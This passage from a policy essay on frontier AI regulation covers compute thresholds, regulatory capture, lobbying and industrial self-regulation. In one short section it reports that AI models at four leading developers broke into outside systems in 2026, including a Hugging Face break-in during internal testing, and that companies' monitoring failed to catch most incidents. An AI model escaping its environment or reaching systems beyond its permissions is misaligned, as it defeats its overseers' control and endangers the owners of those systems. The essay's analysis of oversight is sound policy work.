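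In his veto message, Newsom (2024) was more concerned about rules going out of date, writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Marchant and colleagues describe an American law that failed to do so. Congress tied the requirements for cleaning up ozone pollution to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Congress did not specify what would happen to the requirements when the standard changed, a problem that better drafting would have avoided.

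### How an early rule can fix bad practice in place

Anthropic made the best case for this claim. In July 2024 it compared safety plans to "wet clay" when asking legislators to relax a requirement that developers describe their tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Training can last several months, so a developer would have had to commit to detailed tests of a model it had not yet seen. Anthropic wrote that enforcing standards before any harm "might make sense in a more mature industry where best practices are known", but the industry's first safety policy, Anthropic's own, was less than a year old.

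Suppose California had required every developer in 2024 to run the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models now mostly pass. Developers would have hired people to run the tests, and auditors would have learned to check them. After an accident, a developer could have told a court it had done what the law required. By 2026 the tests would have revealed very little about the danger, but replacing them would have taken a new bill, which any company selling the tests would have had a reason to oppose.

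The objection that rules lag the technology applies mainly to laws that name specific tests, which SB 1047 did not. It did apply to the bill's requirement for reproducible detail.

Bad practices can also become entrenched without a law. Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to the book on the pacing problem, warned that technologies get "locked in" once other economic and technical systems depend on them. The law may then be unable to impose an alternative, even one that was obviously better when the technology was forming. A developer that builds its training systems without good monitoring may find it expensive to add later. A legislature worried about entrenching the wrong practice therefore has to ask whether a bad statute or a bad industry habit would be easier to undo.

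### How soon a threshold of 10²⁶ goes out of date

The numbers in rules go out of date most visibly. SB 1047 and SB 53 both used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and two trends move models across it, one upward and one downward.

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that this requirement halved roughly every eight months.

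At these rates, training runs that now use *C* operations will reach a threshold of *L* operations in 5.2 × log₂(*L*/*C*) months. If a capability now requires *C* operations, and *C* is above *L*, the requirement will fall to the threshold in 8 × log₂(*C*/*L*) months.

| Starting point | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs of 10²⁵ operations, growing | 17 months | 15 to 20 months |
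| A capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, getting cheaper | 19 months | 12 to 33 months |
| A capability that takes 10²⁷ operations, getting cheaper | 27 months | 17 to 47 months |

The ranges use Epoch AI's 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold growth and Ho and colleagues' 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time.

In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. At the trend rate of growth, the largest models should have reached it around November 2025. xAI's Grok-3 crossed it in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), so either the committee had underestimated existing models or xAI was ahead of the trend. If the leading model was just over the threshold in February 2025, models trained with a tenth of the leading model's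 computing power would have reached it by about July 2026. The threshold would then have covered ordinary frontier models as well as exceptional ones. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be above the threshold by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with 61 in its more cautious scenario for 2030 and 528 in its more aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028.

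Grok 4's training run, the largest known to Epoch AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the efficiency trend holds, another developer could match Grok 4's performance about 19 months later with less than 10²⁶ operations, and so would not count as a frontier developer under SB 53.

A legislature therefore has to raise the threshold fivefold every year if it wants to cover only the few largest models, but cut it by almost two-thirds every year if it wants to keep covering every model as capable as those it covers today. A single threshold cannot serve both aims. In 2024 Anthropic proposed letting a state agency raise the threshold, to narrow the law's scope as people learned more about the risks, but it did not mention lowering it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had recognised that efficiency gains might require a lower threshold,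 while better management of the risks might justify a higher one.

SB 1047 would also have covered a model only if its training cost more than $100 million. AI chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% each year, according to Epoch AI. Once $100 million could buy more than 10²⁶ operations, the cost condition would have determined which models the bill covered, and the effective compute threshold would have risen by perhaps half each year. The threshold would have needed to rise faster to keep the number of covered models small, but to fall to keep dangerous capabilities within the law.

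The estimate of falling requirements is much less certain than the estimate of growing budgets. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help make a weapon. They also left out improvements made after the main stage of training, such as better fine-tuning, so the requirements for useful abilities may fall faster than their figure suggests.

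Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to expect slower progress, at least for small developers. Earlier work had put the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. When the researchers removed individual innovations from small models and added estimates from other studies, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: a new network design, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. An amateur with little computing power therefore gains much less from progress than the threefold figure implies. The finding is less reassuring about a well-funded company just below the line of 10²⁶ operations, because that is still an enormous amount of computing.

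This shows that a fixed threshold soon becomes a poor guide to which developers a law should cover, but it doesn't show that the duties themselves go out of date. Duties to test a model for hacking ability before release and to report a break-in make as much sense at 10²⁸ operations as at 10²⁶. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using computing power to make an initial selection of models for closer evaluation. A capable model below the threshold would still be missed, as Newsom feared, but a legislature can fix that by changing the threshold.

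Regulators must also find out how much compute developers use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical means of checking them.

### Laws that leave room for change

Legislators can write laws that need amending less often. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, so a safety test that everyone had abandoned would have stopped counting as reasonable care without any new legislation. The drawback is that a developer might not find out whether it had done enough until it was in court.

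A legislature can also let another body update the details. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's computing threshold without full parliamentary approval. An early version of SB 1047 would have had the Frontier Model Division issue standards and best practices, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Anthropic objected that such an agency would have no firsthand experience of building frontier models and might have "very wide latitude". These concerns are fair, but it is difficult to satisfy a company that raises them while also objecting that statutes are too rigid.

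The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have asked the Attorney General to reconsider every year which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he would have had to consider, among other things, whether developers could tell before training if the law applied to them and whether outsiders could verify it. He could not have added less well-resourced developers, or those far behind the frontier, on his own authority. If he found them dangerous, he would have had to send the legislature a proposal. Legislators removed this provision, one of those meant to help the law keep pace with the technology, after more than a year of complaints that law could not do so. The enacted law leaves all updates to the legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology.

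Marchant's suggested remedies include periodic mandatory reviews and sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A sunset clause automatically removes bad rules, but also good ones if the legislature is deadlocked, which Marchant says happens often. A mandatory review is safer, although legislators can ignore the results.

SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it requires a company to write a plan but does not dictate the contents, so a company that finds a better test can use it. The law also cannot do much about a company that writes a weak plan, which is a real objection, but the opposite of the objection that rules are too rigid.

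### Whether voluntary policies kept up

Voluntary policies can also lag the technology, even though companies revise them often. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions, OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind reached version 3.1 of its own in 2026. Frequent revision helps only if a company notices a danger before it causes harm.

The failures of 2026 were foreseeable. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 had promised to test whether models could copy themselves, and Altman had told the Senate that models should be tested for their ability to escape. Models at four leading developers still got into outside systems. Sanger wrote that, by the companies' own account, the layered early-warning systems designed over the past few years had "clearly failed", and people discovered nearly all the incidents only afterwards.

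One possible reason is that the policies focused too much on release. OpenAI's framework, for example, required biological and chemical safeguards during development only at its highest threshold, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test.

OpenAI corrected itself faster than California could, reporting expanded monitoring within about seven weeks of disclosing the break-in. This is good evidence that companies can repair their rules quickly, but it does not show that they anticipate failures better than legislators do, because both SB 53 and the companies' own precautions had missed this failure. A company can also weaken a policy quickly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

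### The cost of waiting

Regulators have often acted late without disaster. *Social Control of Technological Risks* again uses the car as an example. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone started to clean them up, but the controls eventually caught up. The article counts this as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. Late regulation is more dangerous for frontier AI because the bills concern single incidents with many victims, and nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once a developer has published them.

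Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. The most convincing evidence would be the casualties themselves. The Assembly committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, which says that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared "or even make mitigation impossible".

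Waiting also makes the task larger. Fifteen months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. If the computing power used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year, it would have grown more than sevenfold in that time. The law review article attributes the good safety record of nuclear power and civil aviation partly to technically competent organisations running a fairly small number of facilities or highly standardised equipment. Frontier AI has had a similar advantage, because only a few companies could afford to train the largest models. It will lose much of that advantage if hundreds of models are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2030.

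Acting early also has drawbacks. A useless reporting duty wastes staff time until the legislature repeals it, and a badly designed licence could delay a valuable model for years. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse therefore supports starting with duties to test, publish and report. His advice gives much less support to requiring a licence early, and none to waiting until the harm is obvious.

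## Regulatory capture by weak rules and by strong ones

A legislature that wants its rules to keep up with AI has to learn from the people who build it, and those people have a stake in the rules. Critics use the term "regulatory capture" for two different concerns. Some accuse AI developers of using their pledges and expertise to keep rules weak or prevent them altogether, while others accuse the largest developers of wanting rules so strict that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

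### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation*, George Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He was especially interested in control over who may enter a market. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it, whereas licensing keeps them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Railways used state weight limits against the first long-distance trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

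He also thought that scholars should deduce the purpose of a regulation from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this, because almost any rule benefits somebody. They define capture as regulation repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore:

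- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of federal railway regulation, because the older the regulator got, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

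They also distinguish Stigler's entry barriers from "corrosive capture", in which companies make regulation less strict than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. They think most of the plausible cases in recent decades are corrosive, including some uses of preemption, as when federal bank supervisors overrode state mortgage laws. Capture comes in degrees. A rule that an industry has weakened may still be better for the public than no rule, so proof of some capture is not by itself a reason to repeal a law or avoid passing one.

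The public interest is hard to define for AI. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) named 14 different goals that AI regulation should achieve, although preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews. Opinion polls offer another rough measure. In a CNBC survey reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32% did not. Hardly anyone disputes that preventing a catastrophe is in the public interest, but people disagree about how much innovation to give up for it.

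### The charge that developers keep rules weak

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

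| Channel of influence | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Warning that regulation would cost America an "AI arms race" with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for research centres and supplying computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
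| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be near a "cool tech CEO" |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and some described voluntary commitments as one way this could happen. They counted Anthropic's safety framework and the 2023 White House commitments as agenda-setting, because companies that publish their own standards first give legislators a model to copy. One expert said companies also picked out examples of responsible practice to suggest less need for regulation. On this account, arguing that corporate culture is responsible is itself a way to influence regulation. But a published safety framework also gives legislators information they need, and Wei and colleagues stress that self-regulation can be beneficial.

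The study shows what well-informed outsiders believed companies were doing in early 2024, and the sample was neither random nor large. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured.

Companies can influence legislators more easily when legislators depend on them for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, and in AI these are often the dominant companies, which have interests of their own. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Some of this dependence is harmless. When the California Assembly committee analysed SB 1047, it used OpenAI's claim about how few training examples can change a model's behaviour, which was relevant regardless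 of who made it. Dependence is more dangerous when only the company knows what it has left out.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a broader view of capture. They listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, often accompanied by the claim that regulation stifles innovation. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list also includes companies' contentious readings of copyright, privacy and labour law. A company that breaks or stretches a rule may do harm, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition this is capture only if the company also changes the rule or how officials apply it.

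### Lobbying and election money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). In federal filings for the same quarter, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, though Nvidia used a different accounting method, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated that these three companies' combined spending had risen 61% in a year.

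Lobbying filings list subjects and amounts, but not what a company wanted. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It outspent OpenAI in one quarter, and by October it was circulating a bill for compulsory outside evaluation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore oversimplified when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

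OpenAI's lobbying also covered antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Such protection could help them warn one another about dangerous models. Depending on its wording, it could also make it easier for the leading companies to coordinate against everyone else.

Election spending was larger and more evenly divided. Leading the Future, a political funding network founded in August 2025, had pledges of more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted faster deployment of AI and opposed rules that differed from state to state. On the other side, Anthropic and Dario Amodei backed Public First. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections, by its own count, and Leading the Future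 at least $54 million. CNBC's tally of federal filings up to 20 October was lower, at about $34 million from Leading the Future and $39 million from groups that wanted stronger safeguards.

The two networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and its opponents spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary, 39% to 35%. California's Scott Wiener, whom Public First also supported, won a seat in the House. Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed were elected, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future had chosen many candidates in safe seats.

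A campaign like the one against Bores could also discourage legislators who are never targeted themselves. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many officials had interpreted a 2023 promise by Andreessen Horowitz to fund like-minded candidates as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the industry's political groups were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

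This is good evidence that people in the industry tried to influence the rules, which is part of Carpenter and Moss's third condition, but much weaker evidence of what any one company intended. Brockman's company was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules while he was funding candidates who favoured light regulation.

### The charge that strict rules protect incumbents

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to capture regulation. He said the company was mainly to blame for a wave of state laws that was hurting start-ups. Investors have made similar accusations. Wei and colleagues name Andreessen Horowitz among the accusers and question the sincerity of companies whose warnings about capture seem to serve their own interests. A firm that invests in start-ups gains if they face fewer rules, but its accusation could still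 be true.

The charge of regulatory capture came up again in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to require closer monitoring of models in training. Darren Kimura, whose company specialises in AI control systems, said the requirement could create a "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had said its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views.

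Suppose a law requires every developer to run the four-week biological trial that costs Aldwick, the invented careful developer, $3 million. If Aldwick spends $1 billion on training its model, the trial adds 0.3% to that cost. For a start-up that spends $10 million, it adds 30%. The requirement therefore gives Aldwick an advantage over the start-up, even if Aldwick supports it purely for safety reasons.

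Developers answer that the duties should fall only on a few large companies. Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53's main duties do not apply to companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom made a similar point about compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." If the start-up is exempt, the trial costs it nothing and the law slightly favours it over Aldwick. The exemption is less reassuring to a company about to grow past the threshold.

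OpenAI made its point about small companies while arguing for lighter state regulation. A large company that wants weak rules can therefore benefit from the fear of entry barriers, as Carpenter and Moss would expect. They complain that people who allege capture too often want to abolish the regulation instead of repairing it, although deregulation can also result from capture.

Only three of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it applied. One said that developers were not seeking regulatory barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason had weakened by September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The other said that such barriers mattered little "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", which keep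 most newcomers out anyway.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because such a body might be captured. It says technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It argues that the greater risk is that lawyers, health care, universities and other groups whose work AI threatens might use a regulator to protect themselves.

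A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they can avoid further spending on compliance while their competitors have to catch up. This would explain why Anthropic supported SB 53, which it said would formalise its existing practices. But the competitors that SB 53 forces to catch up are mostly large companies such as Meta and xAI, not start-ups. Anthropic may also have supported the bill simply because it thought the practices were good.

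### Testing both charges on SB 53

If developers want weak rules, they would be expected to support high thresholds, low penalties and vague duties, while incumbents trying to exclude rivals would be expected to support expensive duties that also apply to smaller companies. Readers can check both predictions against the published versions of SB 53, which legislators revised in the summer of 2025.

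| Provision | If developers want weak rules | If incumbents want a barrier | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | High | Low | Rose from $100 million to $500 million |
| Outside audit | None | Required of everyone | Removed |
| Maximum penalty | Low | High | Fell from $10 million to $1 million |
| Incident reporting | Narrow | Broad and costly | Narrowed |

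All four changes fit the charge that developers want weak rules. The new revenue threshold fits the barrier theory especially poorly, because it freed companies earning between $100 million and $500 million, competitors that an incumbent would have wanted to burden. CalChamber's complaint that small developers escaped the main duties fits that theory, but CalChamber opposed the whole bill.

Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture requires more than a pattern of results. The lobbying that preceded the changes is evidence that the industry acted. The changes also plausibly harmed the public, since the July draft might have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

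It is harder to show that the companies knowingly worked against the public interest. They may have believed, as some independent experts might, that audits in an immature field would waste money. Legislators had seen Newsom veto a stronger bill and had reason to write one he would sign. On this record, corrosive capture is a reasonable suspicion but not an established fact, and the barrier charge has very little support.

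The best evidence for that charge dates from 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the kind of control over entry that Stigler described. But a company that wanted a barrier would have kept asking for one, and OpenAI moved the other way before reversing its position in 2026. Anthropic's proposed amendments to SB 1047 do not fit the theory well either, since most of them would have lightened the bill's demands.

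### Rules that can change and rules that are hard to bend

Flexible rules are a good answer to the complaint that law lags technology, but each revision gives companies another chance to influence them. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is set by statute, so a company that wants to raise it has to persuade the legislature, mostly in public. Meanwhile, the number goes out of date. If an agency could change it every year, the threshold could keep up with the technology, but a company would have to persuade only a few officials, who would probably rely on developers for their figures.

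Some European evidence supports this. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry attempts to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Birhane and colleagues write that the EU's code of practice, which companies helped to draft, became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. Carpenter and Moss think that corrosive capture is more likely in an agency than in a legislature, because voters do not approve an agency's decisions in repeated elections.

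SB 53 is the most flexible, because each large developer writes its own safety plan. Whether that is sensible depends on whether officials choosing the wrong test is a greater danger than companies choosing an easy one.

A legislature can reduce the conflict by putting some parts of a rule in the statute and leaving others to an agency. The duties to test a model, report serious incidents and let an outsider see the results belong in the statute because they go out of date slowly and companies have an obvious interest in weakening them. Test methods and computing thresholds go out of date quickly, and an agency can update them. Companies would still have influence over the methods, and a bad enough method can make a duty to test worthless, but they could not remove the duty itself by persuading an official.

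Bringing in more outsiders would dilute the companies' influence. Wei and colleagues recommend giving civil society groups better access to policymaking, especially before anyone has drafted a bill. They admit that consultation can slow policy down, which would make the lag in regulation worse.

### Auditors, public experts and disclosure

An independent auditor can check a company's claims without relying on its good faith, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Anthropic's proposed federal bill would forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract may still be lenient. A government could instead assign the auditor and charge the developer for the audit. Even then, auditors and developers attend the same events and may come to share the same assumptions. Many of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought targeted measures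 could do little about this kind of cultural influence.

Governments can also employ technical staff who can test models themselves. Wei and colleagues suggest fully funding NIST so that officials depend less on the industry's knowledge. Such staff are hard to keep. One expert predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by companies, and an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to offend it. Strict limits on taking such jobs would reduce that temptation but deter some of the experts the government needs. Companies already help pay for some technical advisers in Congress. A former staffer thought that extra expertise sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, which could reflect either better judgement or industry influence.

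Disclosure is cheaper, but most of the experts doubted that it would be enough. One thought that publishing records of lobbyists' meetings with legislators would help only slightly. Publishing the changes that companies ask for would be more useful. In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic named the clauses it wanted removed, so anyone could compare its requests with the final text. But much of the persuasion happens in conversation, including at dinners where, as one think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues, "gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition".

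## When industries have policed themselves well or badly

A company that wants to avoid a law can lobby against it, or it can voluntarily adopt safeguards so that fewer people think the law is worth fighting for. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled the second strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, people have to organise and lobby to get a law passed, and they do so only if the law would improve matters enough to justify the effort. A company can therefore prevent the law by improving matters just enough that the law is no longer worth the effort.

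Voluntary protection that heads off a law can leave the public better off. Suppose a law would give people protection worth 8, and campaigning for it would cost them 3, for a net gain of 5. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth 6, the law would add only 2, which is less than the cost of campaigning. Nobody campaigns, and the public is 1 better off than with the law. Maxwell and colleagues found conditions under which everyone gains. But a shrewd company would offer barely more than 5, just enough to prevent a campaign, and people have to be able to tell real protection from an imitation.

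There is some evidence that companies behave like this. The three economists used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a rise in membership led American companies to release fewer toxic chemicals.

### What the threat of a law is worth

In an invented example, Brant, the careless developer, cares only about money. A law would cost it $10 million. The law has a 60% chance of passing if Brant does nothing and a 30% chance if Brant spends $2 million on voluntary safeguards.

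| Situation | Expected cost of the law | Cost of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance, no safeguards | $6 million | $0 | $6 million |
| 30% chance, safeguards | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| No chance of a law, no safeguards | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| No chance of a law, safeguards | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |

Brant saves $1 million by adopting the safeguards when a law is threatened, but would lose $2 million without the threat. Its motive disappears if the chance of a law is below 20%, because the safeguards then cost more than they can save, even if they remove the threat completely. Brant also has no such motive if the law is certain to pass whatever it does.

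The problem gets harder when several companies face the same threat. Suppose five developers can cut its probability from 60% to 30% by spending $2 million each, with each contributing 6 percentage points. If all five spend the money, each is $1 million better off than if none did. But a developer that drops out saves $2 million and adds only $600,000 to its own expected costs, so each would rather leave the work to the others. In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) names this free riding as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation, because the whole industry often bears the cost of failure.

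These calculations leave out conviction and reputation. Aldwick, the careful developer, might buy the safeguards even with no law in prospect, because its founders believe in them or its customers expect them. Innes and Sam (2008) list other motives, such as avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and frequent inspections, or encouraging stricter standards that hurt rivals more. Removing the threat of a law would therefore leave some reasons for caution in place, but it would take away one that works even on companies that don't care about safety.

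Governments sometimes sponsor voluntary agreements themselves. Lyon (2000) suggests in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that such agreements may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition rules out a binding measure. The 2026 White House accord, which companies signed with a president who opposed new AI legislation, fits this description better than the 2023 commitments, which the Biden administration called a first step towards binding obligations.

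### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Trade associations tend to impose such codes when citizens and officials think an industry is unsafe or cannot be trusted, according to Jennifer Nash, so having a code is poor evidence of a responsible culture.

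Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which prescribed activities rather than results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it set its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had not expelled anyone for this.

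King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with those expected of a factory of its size in the same branch of the industry.

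Members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler models, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. The results are therefore stronger evidence that membership didn't help than that it did harm. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to be members.

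Meanwhile the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A lobbyist could truthfully have called this a great improvement under self-regulation, and only a comparison with non-members could show that members had not led it. The programme may still have contributed indirectly by drawing attention to companies that had not joined, since non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox could investigate this only because the law required factories to report their emissions. They noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries.

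Their method had a weakness, because companies that choose to join may differ from the rest in other ways that affect pollution. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by looking at a company's other factories. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, but that pressure does not directly clean up its plant in Louisiana. The researchers could therefore use such pressure to separate the effect of membership from the effect of what kind of company joins. In data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they also found that members did not reduce their pollution relative to similar non-members. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, which would cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

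The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Defenders of voluntary AI safety have good reason to cite this study, since the frontier bills are about rare disasters rather than routine pollution. One likely reason for the difference between the accident and pollution results is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the emissions. A developer whose model helps a stranger make a pathogen is more like the polluter, because most of the harm falls on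 other people.

Responsible Care changed after the early criticism. By 2002 the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Independent certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005 (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). All the results above use data from 2001 or earlier, so they apply to the programme before it required outside checks.

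### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Nine months later the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his history of what followed. He described safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change.

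The title echoes Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that each licensee was "a hostage of every other licensee". He meant that one more accident could put them all out of business. Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that this fear was realistic because the public could close every nuclear plant and generate electricity in other ways.

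By 2010 a team of about 20 people was inspecting each site every two years, roughly a third of them INPO's own inspectors and the rest on loan from the industry. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a closed room and showed them one another's grades, from 1 for the best plants to 5 for the worst. One executive called the method "management by embarrassment" when describing these meetings to Rees.

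INPO originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees found them tactful and concluded that the inspectors were softening their findings because chief executives worried about seeing frank criticism in writing. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, INPO's chief executive, said this made discussions more candid, but it also meant that outsiders could not read the reports.

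INPO could not always embarrass a company into improving. From 1984 its inspectors repeatedly found serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where employees had slept on the job. Managers resisted despite several inspections and a stern letter to the chief executive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

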